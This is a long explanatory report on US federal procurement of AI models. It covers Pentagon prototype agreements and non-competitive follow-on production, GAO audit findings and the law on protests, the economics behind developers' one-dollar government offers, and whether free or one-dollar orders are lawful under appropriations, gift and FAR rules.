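The prototype label becomes harder to defend as use spreads. In February 2026 OpenAI and the department amended their agreement to cover classified networks and to place OpenAI engineers with military units, including combatant commands. The department could still call the expanded work a demonstration of operational utility, since the statute doesn't limit how many people may take part in a pilot. It also has a reason to prefer the label, because a production award above $100 million requires a senior official's written finding and notice to Congress, while more work under an existing prototype ceiling requires neither. Two of the 18 weapon programs in GAO's audit, both for satellites, plan to deliver everything under successive prototype agreements and never move to production.

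Because each OTA has its own wording, an outsider cannot look up the terms in a standard set of clauses. It can also be hard to establish which text was signed. Biddle (2026), *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that one version of an OpenAI amendment was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says that version was a draft it had rejected.

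### From prototype to production without competition

For the company, the most valuable feature of a prototype agreement is the chance of a follow-on production award. The department may make this award without further competition if it used competitive procedures to choose the participants and they successfully completed the project. The award has no maximum size, so a company that competed for a $2 million trial could then receive a far larger order without competing again.

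For a project to count as "successfully completed" under the department's guidance, the approving official must determine in writing that it met its key technical goals, satisfied the success measures in the agreement, or produced a particularly favorable or unexpected result that justifies production. The official can make that finding for one part of a project while the rest continues. When hundreds of offices are trying out a general-purpose model, at least one favorable result is very likely.

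GAO ruled on the limits of this authority in its 2018 decision *Oracle America*. The Army had given REAN Cloud, a small cloud-services company, a follow-on production agreement to move defense computer systems to the cloud. The agreement was initially worth up to $950 million, which was reduced to $65 million after criticism. Oracle had not competed for the prototype, but GAO accepted that it was a prospective bidder for the production work. GAO upheld Oracle's protest because the prototype agreement had not provided for follow-on production and because REAN had not finished the prototype project, including work the Army had added to it. GAO recommended that the Army terminate the production agreement and either hold a competition or properly justify going without one.

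Congress has since weakened the first ground. An amendment in December 2022 allowed follow-on production even when the original request for proposals had not mentioned it. The December 2024 act let the department make the production award separately, which appears to remove the need for any such provision in the prototype agreement, although the university's guidance still lists it as a requirement. The second ground remains in the statute, though the department's rule on partial success is in tension with it. Under GAO's 2018 reasoning, the classified-network work that OpenAI took on in February 2026 became part of the project, so a competitor could argue that production must wait until that work is done.

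On paper the AI agreements meet the other requirement, since the federal data list both OpenAI's and AIQ Phase's as competed. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* entry for AIQ Phase describes the award as "full & open" but links to no solicitation, so a reader cannot see what the department asked for or who lost. (xAI's selection drew complaints of favoritism.)

Section 1823 of the December 2025 authorization act widened a parallel route, the commercial solutions opening. It allows sole-source follow-on production after an opening for any commercial product or service, where the earlier rule covered only "innovative" ones, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The department must still justify the award. The awards can themselves be OTAs, according to Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026), so a company could go from a pitch to a production order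 without coming under the FAR. The House committee chairman's draft of the next act, *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark*, has a section on transferring money to speed prototypes into production.

The department moved to wider deployment on May 1, 2026, when it signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), to put their models on classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the department left Anthropic out because of a dispute over safety restrictions. At least four of the seven companies had no part in the 2025 CDAO prototypes, so their agreements cannot be follow-on production from those prototypes.

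### Where a rival can complain

Congress has never created a protest process for OTAs, and GAO generally will not review how an agency chose the winner of one. GAO will consider whether the agency had the right to use an OTA at all, and it considered Oracle's protest on that basis. In a 2024 decision, it also accepted a case about a multi-phase OTA in which the agency was narrowing the pool of competitors for a possible later contract.

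In 2024 the Court of Federal Claims decided that it could hear a dispute over an OTA that included at least the possibility of a follow-on production contract. A company objecting to one of the AI agreements would therefore have a better chance of being heard in that court if the agreement looked like the first stage of a large purchase. The company would also have to be an actual or prospective bidder, a test that Percipient.ai failed. A rival challenging a prototype agreement with no prospect of a production contract would have to go to a federal district court instead.

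The AI agreements could also be challenged under the department's own regulation, which dates from 2000 and allows prototype OTAs only for projects "directly relevant to weapons or weapons systems", although Congress has since made the statute much broader. In *Telesto Group v. United States*, a June 2025 case about an Army business system, the Court of Federal Claims remarked in a footnote that a challenge on this ground might have succeeded, but Telesto had not raised it. The AI agreements cover "warfighting and enterprise domains", and an office assistant for enterprise use is hard to describe as relevant to weapons.

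### What GAO found in 2025

GAO analyzed federal contract data for fiscal 2021 through 2024 and compared them with the department's reports to Congress. It also studied 18 weapon programs that had used prototype OTAs: eight in Army air and missile defense, four in Army long-range weapons and six in space. GAO chose these programs because their portfolios used OTAs heavily, so the results do not represent the whole department.

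Total OTA obligations grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. Prototypes accounted for over $16 billion of the 2024 total and production agreements for $2 billion. The $2 billion understates how much production followed from prototypes, because the department can also use standard contracts for production and does not systematically track them. When officials compiled a list by hand for Congress, they reported 48 such contracts, but GAO found that only seven were production contracts that followed from prototypes. The department therefore cannot say how often its prototypes lead to anything that troops use.

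The department also cannot say how well OTAs attract new suppliers. About 94 percent of the money went to agreements that cited significant participation by a nontraditional contractor, but one subcontractor can be enough to qualify an agreement. The department did not know how much of the money nontraditional contractors received. Ten vendors accounted for 57 percent of obligations, though four of them pass most of the money on to members of industry consortia.

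Ten of the 18 weapon programs had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts before production. Two intended to use the follow-on authority, two would stay with prototypes, and four had not decided. Officials who preferred standard contracts cited the government's right to terminate and its better view of a contractor's costs. One official who had signed a production OTA thought the government would have got a better deal under the FAR. Army leaders told some programs that they were too expensive for an OTA.

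AI purchases may not follow the same pattern, because most of these programs were developing complicated hardware that needed further testing and new supply chains. The same officials considered existing commercial products less risky and better suited to production OTAs, and the one software-heavy program planned to use the follow-on authority. This suggests that frontier models are among the likelier candidates for production without competition.

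### The case for widening the authority, and the case against

Officials in GAO's study mostly said that OTAs saved time. One Space Force team cut two to three months from a selection process it had expected to take five months, partly by hearing oral presentations. Officials also liked drafting the work statement with the company. This makes sense for AI, because neither side may know at the outset what the model can usefully do. But award times ranged from about one month to 16 months, and the department's guide calls it a myth that OTAs are always faster. Some take longer because every term is open to negotiation.

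The argument about new suppliers is weaker for the large AI developers than for a small maker of lasers or sensors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell to agencies through the GSA schedule, under the FAR, so they do not need an OTA to reach the government. Standard contracts are also becoming less burdensome. According to the National Law Review, the December 2025 act raised the value at which a contractor must certify its cost data from $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts awarded after June 30, 2026, and eased other cost rules for nontraditional contractors. An OTA still offers these companies joint development and a route to production.

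MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, published a proposal to go much further. *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (Kwastel and Murphy, 2026) argues that the administration has told officials to prefer OTAs for commercial products while the statute still ties them to research and prototypes. It proposes a new section, 4022a, to allow purely commercial purchases without a prototype or any of the four conditions. Officials would use competition as far as practicable or rely on a "recent and relevant" earlier competition. The proposal would also repeal the weapons-only regulation. Its best precedent is the OTA powers that NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and several other agencies already have without such limits.

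The proposal would at least end the need to describe a commercial subscription as a prototype. It would also let the department buy a product in bulk without a successful trial first. Contracting officials told GAO that a similar idea in an earlier Senate bill would require careful planning because no prototype phase would test the technology. Kwastel and Murphy acknowledge that the FAR already has simplified procedures for buying commercial products, but they leave the role of those procedures to a separate paper. How the proposal compares with those procedures matters most for AI models, which agencies can already buy that way.

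Critics worry more about the secrecy that the existing authority allows. One expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that OTAs are "the perfect way to facilitate sweetheart deals". That is one person's opinion and doesn't show misconduct, but the same department chooses the participants, judges whether they succeeded and awards the production work, and few outsiders can object. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, criticizes the minimal transparency in military AI and says companies help shape the rules for buying and testing their own products. CDAO did not fully explain to DefenseScoop how it had vetted the four developers' models before the awards. Jack Poulson, who investigates military technology contracts, has described public transparency about OTAs as "crumbling".

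The shortage of experienced staff is a more immediate objection to widening the authority. OTAs have fewer standard clauses, so the government depends on the judgment of the official who writes the agreement. One defense office told GAO that it had turned down requests for production OTAs because it lacked people qualified to handle them.

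## Why AI developers sell to government for almost nothing

Unlike the defense agreements, the one-dollar offers on the GSA schedule gave developers no prospect of large payments, and developers had to cover the computing cost of every question federal employees asked. GSA's explanation is that agencies wanted to try the tools first. That is probably true, but it better explains why agencies accepted the offers than why companies made them.

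OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) similarly presents the one-dollar price as a way to reduce paperwork and let public servants help shape how government uses AI. It cites a Pennsylvania pilot in which state employees saved an average of about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. A year later, an OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that the program had helped agencies "plan for continued use".

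A trial makes sense for a product that is hard to judge from a description. But a developer could have run one with a few hundred seats for three months, whereas these offers covered whole departments for about a year. Companies that offer free trials generally hope to make sales afterward, so the official account is compatible with most of the commercial motives below.

### Motives and evidence

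The best-supported motive is winning paid renewals. Google's and OpenAI's terms both provided for paid use after the promotion. Outside analysts expected the companies to seek paid business from the start. Constellation Research's *LLMs on sale* (2025) described the offers as a sensible "land-expand" strategy, in which a company enters cheaply and sells more later. Shadid's opinion piece *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* (2025) compared them to the small pilots that preceded Palantir's large defense contracts. Neither source had inside information, and the developers have not published their forecasts. Federal rules use the term "buying-in" for pricing below cost in the hope of recovering the loss later.

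Developers also need enough money to last until those renewals. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) argues that capital is subsidizing low prices at partnerships such as Microsoft and OpenAI, which helps them become part of customers' operations while the market is still forming. The paper leaves open whether these early gains will last if the investment proves unsustainable.

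The second motive is competition. Anthropic matched OpenAI's price within a week and offered it more widely, as PYMNTS noted in *Anthropic Offers Claude to US Government Workers for $1*. Later rivals charged even less. These later offers look more like self-defense than an attempt to shut rivals out, since few agencies would pay $191 per user for one assistant when they could get another for their whole staff for a dollar. The companies may still have wanted to shut each other out, but the offers let agencies order competing products, so they could not exclude a rival that could afford to match them.

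Smaller companies, such as Ask Sage, were more exposed. In what economists call limit pricing, an established seller cuts prices to tie up customers before a newcomer arrives, leaving the newcomer too few to survive. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the economics of switching suppliers, describes this tactic but warns that a low introductory price can be below cost without being predatory. In federal software, deep discounts often come from newcomers. Garland (2025), writing for the trade association NetChoice, argues that newcomers discount heavily for a chance to displace incumbents. That describes OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 better than Microsoft, which was already selling office software across the government when it made Copilot free for a year.

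A well-known customer can also help a company sell to others. When OpenAI extended its 2026 offer to state, local and tribal governments, which brought the eligible public workforce to about 23 million people, it advertised results from federal users. It said that literature reviews at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that had taken days or months now mostly produced an initial report in under 30 minutes. OpenAI chose the five examples it gave, and two came from state agencies that the dollar offer did not cover. But Constellation Research predicted that large companies would ask for similar prices, which may be one reason the developers restricted the offers to government and gave them end dates.

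Developers could also learn how agencies work. In GSA's announcement of the Grok offer, xAI said it wanted to "deeply understand the needs of our government". OpenAI says it does not train its models on ChatGPT Enterprise data, so it could mainly learn which tasks people use the product for and how heavily. That information is valuable at renewal. In December 2025 Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop that he expected vendors to base renewal prices on usage during the promotion and to show agencies a "computed cost".

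The case that low prices help developers recover the cost of security approval is weaker. Much of the cost of FedRAMP authorization is fixed, so a developer can spread it across more customers. But one-dollar orders bring in almost nothing, and ChatGPT Enterprise received its authorization only after OpenAI's offer had begun. OpenAI may have hoped the offer would create enough demand to justify paying for approval. xAI's offer had a clearer link to security costs, because it let agencies upgrade to subscriptions that met federal security standards.

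Developers may have cut prices partly to win political goodwill, though this motive is hard to rule out or measure. OpenAI announced its offer about two weeks after the White House published its AI Action Plan, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the offer as "delivering on" that plan. His comment is weak evidence of motive, because companies routinely praise government policy in joint announcements. Any goodwill Anthropic gained from its own offer did not last, as GSA removed it from the schedule six months later. The government may also have pushed for low prices. Constellation Research thought it was "getting good at squeezing technology vendors".

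### How a low first price can repay the buyer

A switching cost is what a buyer must spend again when it changes suppliers. For an agency using an AI assistant, this could include retraining staff, rewriting saved instructions and connecting a new product to its files. Once an agency has made this investment, its supplier can charge more than a competitor would, up to the point where switching becomes worthwhile. Suppliers expect this, so they compete hard for the first sale.

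In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two identical sellers compete for one buyer over two periods. Serving the buyer costs a seller *c*₁ in the first period and *c*₂ in the second, and switching sellers costs the buyer *s*. The seller that wins the first sale can charge just under *c*₂ + *s* in the second period, because its rival will not charge less than *c*₂ and the buyer would also have to pay *s* to switch. Both sellers foresee this extra profit of *s*, so they bid the first price down to *c*₁ − *s*. The buyer pays *c*₁ + *c*₂ in total, the same as if switching were free.

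Suppose that a seat costs $60 a year to serve and that switching suppliers costs the agency $50 per seat. The supplier charges $10 in the first year and $110 in the second, and the total of $120 equals the cost of two years' service. Klemperer (2005) writes in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* that in such models the bargain prices "exactly compensate" buyers for the higher prices later. The buyer is compensated even if it doesn't anticipate the increase, because competition between sellers returns the later profit to it. If this model applies, a one-dollar offer gives the agency some of the developer's future profits in advance, as a discount.

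### When the buyer ends up worse off

The model works only if the first-year price can fall as far as necessary. If switching costs the agency $100 per seat instead of $50, the second-year price rises to $160 and the first-year price would have to be minus $40, with the supplier paying the agency to use the product. If the price stops at zero, the agency pays $160 for two years of service that cost $120 to provide. The federal offers were close to zero, so agencies with high switching costs may not have been fully compensated in advance for higher prices later.

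A supplier that has cut its price to zero can still improve its offer by adding free services. OpenAI offered training and worked with two consulting firms, Slalom and Boston Consulting Group, to help agencies deploy ChatGPT. But training that costs the supplier $40 may be worth less than $40 to the agency. Farrell and Klemperer point out that sellers can also waste their expected profits on marketing that does little for the buyer.

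Low prices followed by high ones also distort how much people use a product. Klemperer gives the example of printers that are sold below cost but need expensive ink. People buy a better printer than they need, then print too little. Agency staff might likewise use a free assistant for tasks worth less than the computing they use, then stop using it for worthwhile tasks when the price rises above cost.

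Competition among sellers may be weaker than the model assumes. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs usually raise profits, because sellers focus on their existing customers and compete less for their rivals' customers. Klemperer acknowledges that there is little convincing evidence from real markets, though the limited laboratory evidence supports this conclusion. Agencies do benefit from the number of developers. In one model that Farrell and Klemperer discuss, when at least three firms sell similar products, they compete for new customers until they have given up the profits they expect to make later. A supplier can also exploit customers who can't easily switch by letting quality decline, so a price guarantee only partly protects the buyer.

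The government could reduce an existing supplier's advantage by changing how it buys. Cabral and Greenstein (1990), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, studied a 1970s dispute in which agencies complained that GSA ignored the cost of converting their programs when it chose between computer suppliers. They compared a central buyer that always takes the lowest bid with individual offices that count their own switching costs. The central buyer forces existing suppliers to bid lower but makes some offices switch at high cost. Ignoring switching costs saves the government money when most offices already use the lower-cost supplier, since few have to move, but loses money when most use the higher-cost one. In one simulation, with half the offices attached to each supplier, the best policy was to count about a fifth of the switching cost.

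OneGov works more like the second arrangement, because GSA negotiates the discounts but each agency chooses its own product. An agency that does not want to switch suppliers can therefore end up paying more at renewal.

### How many customers must stay

A free year could pay for itself even if most seats aren't renewed. Suppose a seat costs the developer $60 a year to serve and agencies renew at $191, the price they paid for ChatGPT Enterprise before the dollar offer. The developer loses $60 on each seat in the first year and earns $131 on each renewed seat in each paid year. If renewed seats stay for two paid years, the developer breaks even when about 23 percent of seats renew, because 60 ÷ (2 × 131) = 0.23. This calculation ignores the dollar fee and discounting (the lower value of money received later).

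The answer changes a great deal with the inputs, all of which are assumed.

| Cost to serve a seat for a year | Renewal at $100 | Renewal at $191 | Renewal at $720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 13% must stay | 6% | 1% |
| $60 | 75% | 23% | 5% |
| $100 | Cannot break even | 55% | 8% |

The $720 column uses the commercial price of about $60 a month reported in Maginative's *OpenAI Is Offering ChatGPT Enterprise to the Entire Federal Government for $1*. Agencies were already paying far less, so $191 is a more realistic renewal price. At that price, a developer whose serving cost is above about $127 per seat cannot recover the cost of the free year within two paid years, even if every seat renews. Security approval could also raise the break-even share. If a developer spent $20 million on approval solely for this offer and supplied a million seats, that would add $20 per seat and raise the share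 from 23 to 31 percent.

The developers have not published their costs for serving a federal seat or token, and neither they nor GSA has published renewal rates. The table can therefore show only that the offers might have been profitable.

Federal mainframe purchases from 1972 to 1983 offer a rough historical comparison. *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages* (Greenstein, 1990) examined offices that had equipment from only one supplier. That supplier's share of new purchases ranged from 46 percent for Control Data to 84 percent for Honeywell among the main vendors. IBM's share was 56 percent.

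All of these figures are well above 23 percent, but they cover only offices that bought another computer, and an agency with an AI subscription can stop paying. Changing mainframes could also mean converting large programs, while someone who only asks a chatbot questions has less to move. Greenstein found that compatibility mattered. Offices with older IBM machines that were hard to upgrade were less likely to choose IBM again. The data could not show whether offices stayed with a supplier because they were satisfied or because leaving was expensive or difficult. ChatGPT renewals would be similarly ambiguous, since an agency might renew because the trial went well or because leaving was too much trouble.

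### What metered renewal changes

The calculation above treats all seats alike, but heavy users cost more to serve and are probably more likely to stay. Suppose an agency has 1,000 seats, of which 250 cost $180 a year each to serve and 750 cost $20. The average is still $60, so the free year costs the developer $60,000. If the agency renews only the 250 heavy users at $191, the developer keeps 25 percent of its seats, which is above the break-even share. But it earns only $11 a year on each, so over two years it recovers just $5,500 of the $60,000.

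Charging by the token solves this problem for the developer. If it charges twice what the tokens cost to supply, the same 250 people bring in $90,000 a year against a cost of $45,000. Over two years the developer makes a $90,000 profit, more than enough to cover the free year. Its profit now depends on how much use continues, regardless of how many seats the agency keeps.

| Token price, as a multiple of serving cost | Yearly use needed for two years, as a share of use in the free year |
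|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 100% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 3 times | 25% |

Use can also grow above its free-year level, for example if employees start giving the model longer tasks, whereas an agency is unlikely to buy more seats than it has staff. Metering is therefore more attractive to a developer that expects heavy use. But under metering, a developer could lose money even with many renewals if people rarely used the product.

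Whether OpenAI profits from selling tokens to agencies at half price depends on its serving cost, which it keeps private. If its standard price is four times that cost, agencies still pay twice the cost. If the standard price is only twice the cost, the discount removes the whole margin, and OpenAI never recovers the cost of the free year from these sales.

*How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, argues that the efficient price of a token equals the cost of processing one more, but that a profit-maximizing company will usually choose more complicated pricing, such as a subscription fee plus a charge for use. OpenAI's standard terms follow this pattern, but its government offer has no license fee or minimum spending, so an agency that stops using ChatGPT owes nothing. OpenAI now earns money from these agencies only when they use its models, which gives it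 a financial reason to provide the training and onboarding included in the offer.

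## Whether free and one-dollar offers are lawful

The one-dollar offers are probably lawful when an agency accepts them through a proper order. A free trial that an employee starts without a contract is riskier. No published GAO, GSA or Justice Department opinion appears to settle the question for AI products, and GAO dismissed the Ask Sage protests without deciding it. The closest guidance is in older GAO decisions about stenographers, real estate brokers and payroll software. In those, GAO generally let agencies accept free services if a formal contract covered them.

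### Free services and later bills

The Antideficiency Act limits what agencies spend and also bars them from accepting "voluntary services", except in emergencies involving human life or property (31 U.S.C. 1342). The Congressional Research Service traces the ban to 1884, when the Interior Department's Indian Office had no money to pay its temporary workers and they asked Congress for payment. Congress provided the money but barred agencies from accepting such services again. An official who breaks the ban can be suspended or dismissed, and a willful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

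Congress wanted to prevent surprise bills, so GAO and the Justice Department apply the ban on voluntary services only to those that might lead to one. They call a service "gratuitous" if the provider has given up any right to payment, and agencies may accept it. The distinction determines whether an official has broken the law, even though "voluntary" and "gratuitous" sound much the same in everyday English.

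GAO requires a written waiver of payment before the work starts. Its *Department of the Treasury--Acceptance of Voluntary Services* (2014) concerned four people who worked unpaid in Treasury's international affairs office in 2010 and 2011. Treasury argued that all four had waived their pay orally, but GAO found a violation because none had signed an advance agreement stating that they expected no payment and waiving any future claim. Statements that Treasury employees wrote afterward did not count. People also cannot waive pay that a statute guarantees them, but no statute sets the price of a chatbot, so a developer can waive its fee.

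A formal contract can replace the waiver. GAO's *No-Cost Contracts for Event Planning Services* (2007) dealt with a company that offered to plan agencies' conferences for free and keep the fees it collected from attendees and exhibitors. GAO ruled that services under a formal contract are not voluntary if the agency owes nothing and the company expects no payment from it. It took a similar view in 1928, when it let the Federal Trade Commission receive free transcripts from a stenographic contractor that sold copies to the public.

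A one-dollar AI order is an easier case, because the agency pays the full price in the order and the developer has no right to ask for more. During both world wars, the government also paid executives on loan from business a dollar a year, partly to avoid violating this ban.

A $0 order should also be lawful, provided the agency can't incur charges under it. AI products need checking for this because they often have usage limits. If the terms let the supplier bill automatically for use above an allowance, the agency has a financial obligation, and GAO's reasoning about no-cost contracts does not apply. Carahsoft sold extra ChatGPT usage as separate credit packs, so an agency had to choose to buy more.

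According to GSA's *No-cost contracting guidance for conference, meeting, event and trade show planning services*, GAO has not specifically looked at whether an agency can obtain work central to its mission this way, but GSA would find it hard to treat such work differently from other work.

### Gifts to an agency

An agency may not add to its appropriation from outside sources, which lawyers call augmentation, unless Congress has allowed it to. Otherwise, agencies could carry on work that Congress had declined to fund. A related statute requires officials to deposit in the Treasury any money they receive for the government. An agency therefore needs statutory authority to keep a gift for its own use. Congress has given that authority to some departments, including Treasury and Commerce, but the terms vary, and a statute that covers donated property may not cover a hosted service.

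An agency with a valid no-cost contract does not need to rely on a gift statute. In 2003 GSA proposed to have real estate brokers represent it without charge and collect their commissions from landlords. GAO found that the augmentation and deposit rules did not apply, because GSA would receive services and no money.

In January 2004, GAO reached the opposite result for the Small Business Administration, which had hired a contractor to help review its lenders and then made the lenders pay the contractor's fees. GAO explained later that year that the agency did not have a no-cost contract and was improperly getting others to pay its contractor. GSA, by contrast, owed its brokers nothing if a landlord failed to pay.

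Under that test, the AI offers are not augmentation. A developer that charges $1 or nothing gives up its own revenue and hands the agency no money. Amazon's credits also look like an ordinary discount, to the extent that they reduce what an agency owes Amazon. The result would change if a developer gave an agency cash to hire trainers, or paid a consulting firm that the agency had hired.

This distinction is arguably a formal one, since an agency with free ChatGPT has more resources than Congress gave it, even if no money changed hands. But any steep discount has the same effect, and officials are supposed to seek discounts.

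### Gifts to employees

With limited exceptions, federal employees may not accept anything of monetary value from a company that does business with their agency or wants to. The *FAR Overhaul* keeps this rule, which protects officials' impartiality, in its rewritten ethics chapter.

An account that an agency gets through a $1 or $0 order belongs to the agency, and employees use it for official work. Federal ethics regulations do not count something the government secures under a contract as a gift to the employee who uses it. An employee at Health and Human Services could therefore use the department's ChatGPT account regardless of its market value.

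Different rules apply when a salesperson gives a government employee a personal subscription. The main exception for small gifts covers items worth $20 or less on one occasion, up to $50 a year from one source. A free year of a $20-a-month subscription is worth $240, which exceeds both limits. A free version that anyone can use is not a gift under these rules, although an agency may forbid it for official work on security grounds.

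The risk is greatest for the officials who choose suppliers. If a contractor gives one of them a gift to win a contract or better treatment, then after a hearing the agency can terminate the contractor's right to continue the work and begin proceedings to bar it from future contracts.

### Selling below cost

Section 3.501 of the FAR defines buying-in as making an offer below expected cost in the hope of recovering the loss, either by increasing the contract amount after award or by winning "follow-on contracts at artificially high prices". The section does not make buying-in illegal, but it warns that the practice may reduce competition or lead to poor performance, and it makes contracting officers responsible for limiting the damage.

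The FAR rewrite kept the buying-in section's number and substance, and its text differs from the codified version in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 3.5* (2026) only in cross-references. The council that maintains the FAR released the new version of the chapter in September 2025, according to the law firm Schwabe's *FAR Council Releases Revisions to Parts 3, 17 and 45*. Agencies then adopted it individually. For example, the Commerce Department's *PM 2026-06 FAR RFO Deviation* (2025) put it into effect there on January 15, 2026.

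In June 2026 the council proposed to make the rewritten chapter permanent. A summary by another law firm, Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process*, lists no change to buying-in. But Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* explains that the council has also proposed that FAR sections not required by statute expire after four years unless it renews them. Section 3.501 cites no statute, so the expiry may apply to it.

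A one-dollar price for a whole department is almost certainly below the cost of serving it. Whether it is buying-in depends on what the developer expected to charge later. The price in OpenAI's replacement offer is half its usual token price, which is hard to call artificially high, although OpenAI also sets the usual price. The developers' unpublished forecasts would be better evidence of what they expected.

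Even if the offers counted as buying-in, the contracting officer's main duty would offer the government little protection in AI purchases. Officers must keep the company from recovering its loss through change orders or through follow-on contracts "subject to cost analysis", meaning a review of the seller's own costs. For commercial products such as ChatGPT, officials normally look at market prices instead, so a developer could recover its loss at ordinary commercial rates without any official examining its costs.

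The section's other advice, which fits AI better, is that the government should seek a price commitment covering as much of the program as practical, through a multiyear contract or priced options for later purchases. Most of the first AI offers had no stated price for the following year. Ask Sage's complaint about lost competition rested partly on these missing prices, according to *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025). The concern is reasonable, but the FAR says only that the government "should" seek such a commitment, so officials can proceed without one.

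GAO has repeatedly refused to treat a low price as a reason to cancel an award. In *Diemaster Tool, Inc.* (1990), the Army bought turbine shafts from Textron Lycoming at $2,404 each. Diemaster, which offered $2,932, pointed out that Textron had quoted $6,080 for the same part in 1986 and called the new price a buy-in. GAO dismissed the protest because a buy-in is not illegal and a company may choose to sell at a loss for its own business reasons.

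A one-dollar price for ChatGPT is not especially strange compared with the negative prices other companies have offered the government. Richard Lieberman, a contracting consultant, describes a 2001 case in which GAO accepted a travel company's offer to charge nothing in the first period and pay the government a rebate in each later one. In 2021 GAO also allowed a construction company to propose a negative price for finishing work early.

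GAO's reasoning depends on the price being fixed. If the company has guessed wrong, it bears the loss because it can't raise the price during the contract. In a 2001 decision, GAO applied the same rule to fixed labor rates. A fixed, below-cost price per token would probably be lawful for the same reason. But the agency would have less protection than under a one-dollar order, because a fixed rate doesn't limit how many tokens its staff use.

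An agency can still reject a company if it doubts the company can do the work. It can also test whether a low fixed price shows that the bidder has misunderstood the job, but only if it announced that test in advance, according to SmallGovCon's *Here's Why "The Other Guy's Price Is Too Low" Often Fails*. Neither exception gives much basis for rejecting the AI offers, because GSA never ran a competition for them in which it could have announced a test, and the large developers could evidently supply the product.

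Ask Sage also argued that comparable commercial products cost $20 to $35 per user per month. A contracting officer must find a price fair and reasonable, but this requirement mainly protects the government from overpaying. In the turbine case, GAO reaffirmed that an agency may not reject a responsible bidder solely because its price is unreasonably low. That ruling concerned sealed bids, so it does not bind GSA directly, but it suggests that Ask Sage would probably have lost on this point.

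The FAR's ethics chapter also says officers should report patterns that may indicate an antitrust violation, including "follow-the-leader pricing." Anthropic followed OpenAI's price, but at GSA's public invitation, and cutting a price to match a competitor is normal competition. Reporting would make sense only with some evidence that the companies had coordinated their prices.

### Whether a dollar is a real price

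A contract needs consideration, which means each side must give something in return. American courts rarely ask whether the amount is adequate, although some will disregard a token sum that disguises a gift. If the AI orders lacked consideration, they would be gifts, and agencies would need a statute that lets them accept gifts or a written waiver.

GAO's closest precedent involves software offered for free. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) asked three small businesses for quotes on a web-based payroll tracking service. Elation Systems quoted $0, while the other two quoted $449,000 and $1,015,950, according to SmallGovCon's *Offeror's Winning Bid Of $0.00 Was Acceptable, Says GAO*. HUD doubted that Elation could perform at that price and chose the $449,000 offer. After protests, HUD reconsidered, and the Small Business Administration certified that Elation could do the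 job. HUD then awarded Elation the contract at $0.

The two losing companies argued that a contract for $0 was void. GAO disagreed in September 2015, explaining that consideration "need not be monetary", according to an excerpt in *FAR 16.103* on Wifcon, a website that collects contract decisions. HUD had promised to use the software on projects worth $8 billion, which would put it in front of more than 6,000 users. Elation expected the customers gained from this exposure, along with savings on marketing, to more than cover the cost of running the service.

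OpenAI and Anthropic could make the same argument on a much larger scale, since GSA says the OneGov offers made AI available to about 3.4 million people. They also received a dollar per order. However, their exposure is less certain, which favors a challenger, because HUD committed to using Elation's service, while an agency that orders ChatGPT doesn't promise that anyone will open it. A real chance of winning paid customers should still count as a benefit.

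In the older no-cost decisions, the conference planner, the brokers and the stenographic contractor all expected to earn money from third parties. AI developers earn nothing from third parties under these orders, and hope that the agency itself will pay them later. The HUD case is closer to the AI orders, because GAO upheld the contract even though HUD had also barred Elation from charging users. It is not a complete answer, since GAO's passage on consideration doesn't address the ban on voluntary services. But that ban exists to prevent claims under the current contract, and hoping for a later contract doesn't give the developer such a claim.

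The companies' commercial motives therefore strengthen the legal case for these offers. A company that expects renewals, publicity or information about how agencies work is making a bargain, even if it turns out badly for the agency. It would look more like a donor if it expected nothing in return. Microsoft's free year of Copilot is even easier to classify as a purchase because it came as part of a 36-month agreement.

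### A one-dollar order compared with a free trial

Suppose a contracting officer at a benefits agency orders a year of ChatGPT from the GSA schedule for $1. The officer has authority to bind the agency, which commits a dollar from its appropriation. The written terms limit what OpenAI can charge, so it would have no basis for later claiming the $191 per user that agencies used to pay. A court or GAO would probably find the price lawful.

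Suppose a program manager at the same agency signs 50 people up for a free three-month trial on a developer's website. No contracting officer takes part, and the company signs no waiver. By GAO's reasoning in the Treasury case, the agency has probably accepted voluntary services if the company does any substantial work for it, such as processing its case files. Website terms that call the trial free would help, but GAO wants the provider to waive future claims expressly. If the trial becomes a paid subscription unless someone cancels, the terms could instead give the company a basis for claiming payment later.

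Companies sometimes bill for work they did for free. Futures, Inc. ran a website that helped military reservists find civilian jobs, and it opened the site to active-duty soldiers without charge while it sought an Army contract. The Army never awarded the contract, and Futures eventually claimed about $24 million. In *Futures, Inc*, Administrative Judge Prouty (2026) rejected the claim for the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals. Saliman (2026) explains in *ASBCA Rejects Contractor's $24 Million Claim for "Gratis" Performance* that no contracting officer had awarded a contract, the two sides had never settled its terms, and Futures had not sent the Army an invoice during the years of free service.

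The board ruled similarly against a company that had lent Walter Reed, a military hospital, some washable keyboards to try. Ten months after asking for them back, the company sent invoices of $1,744 for the samples and $118,773 for product development. According to PubKGroup's *Providing Agency with Sales Samples Does Not Create Implied-in-Fact Contract*, the board found no contract and dismissed the appeal.

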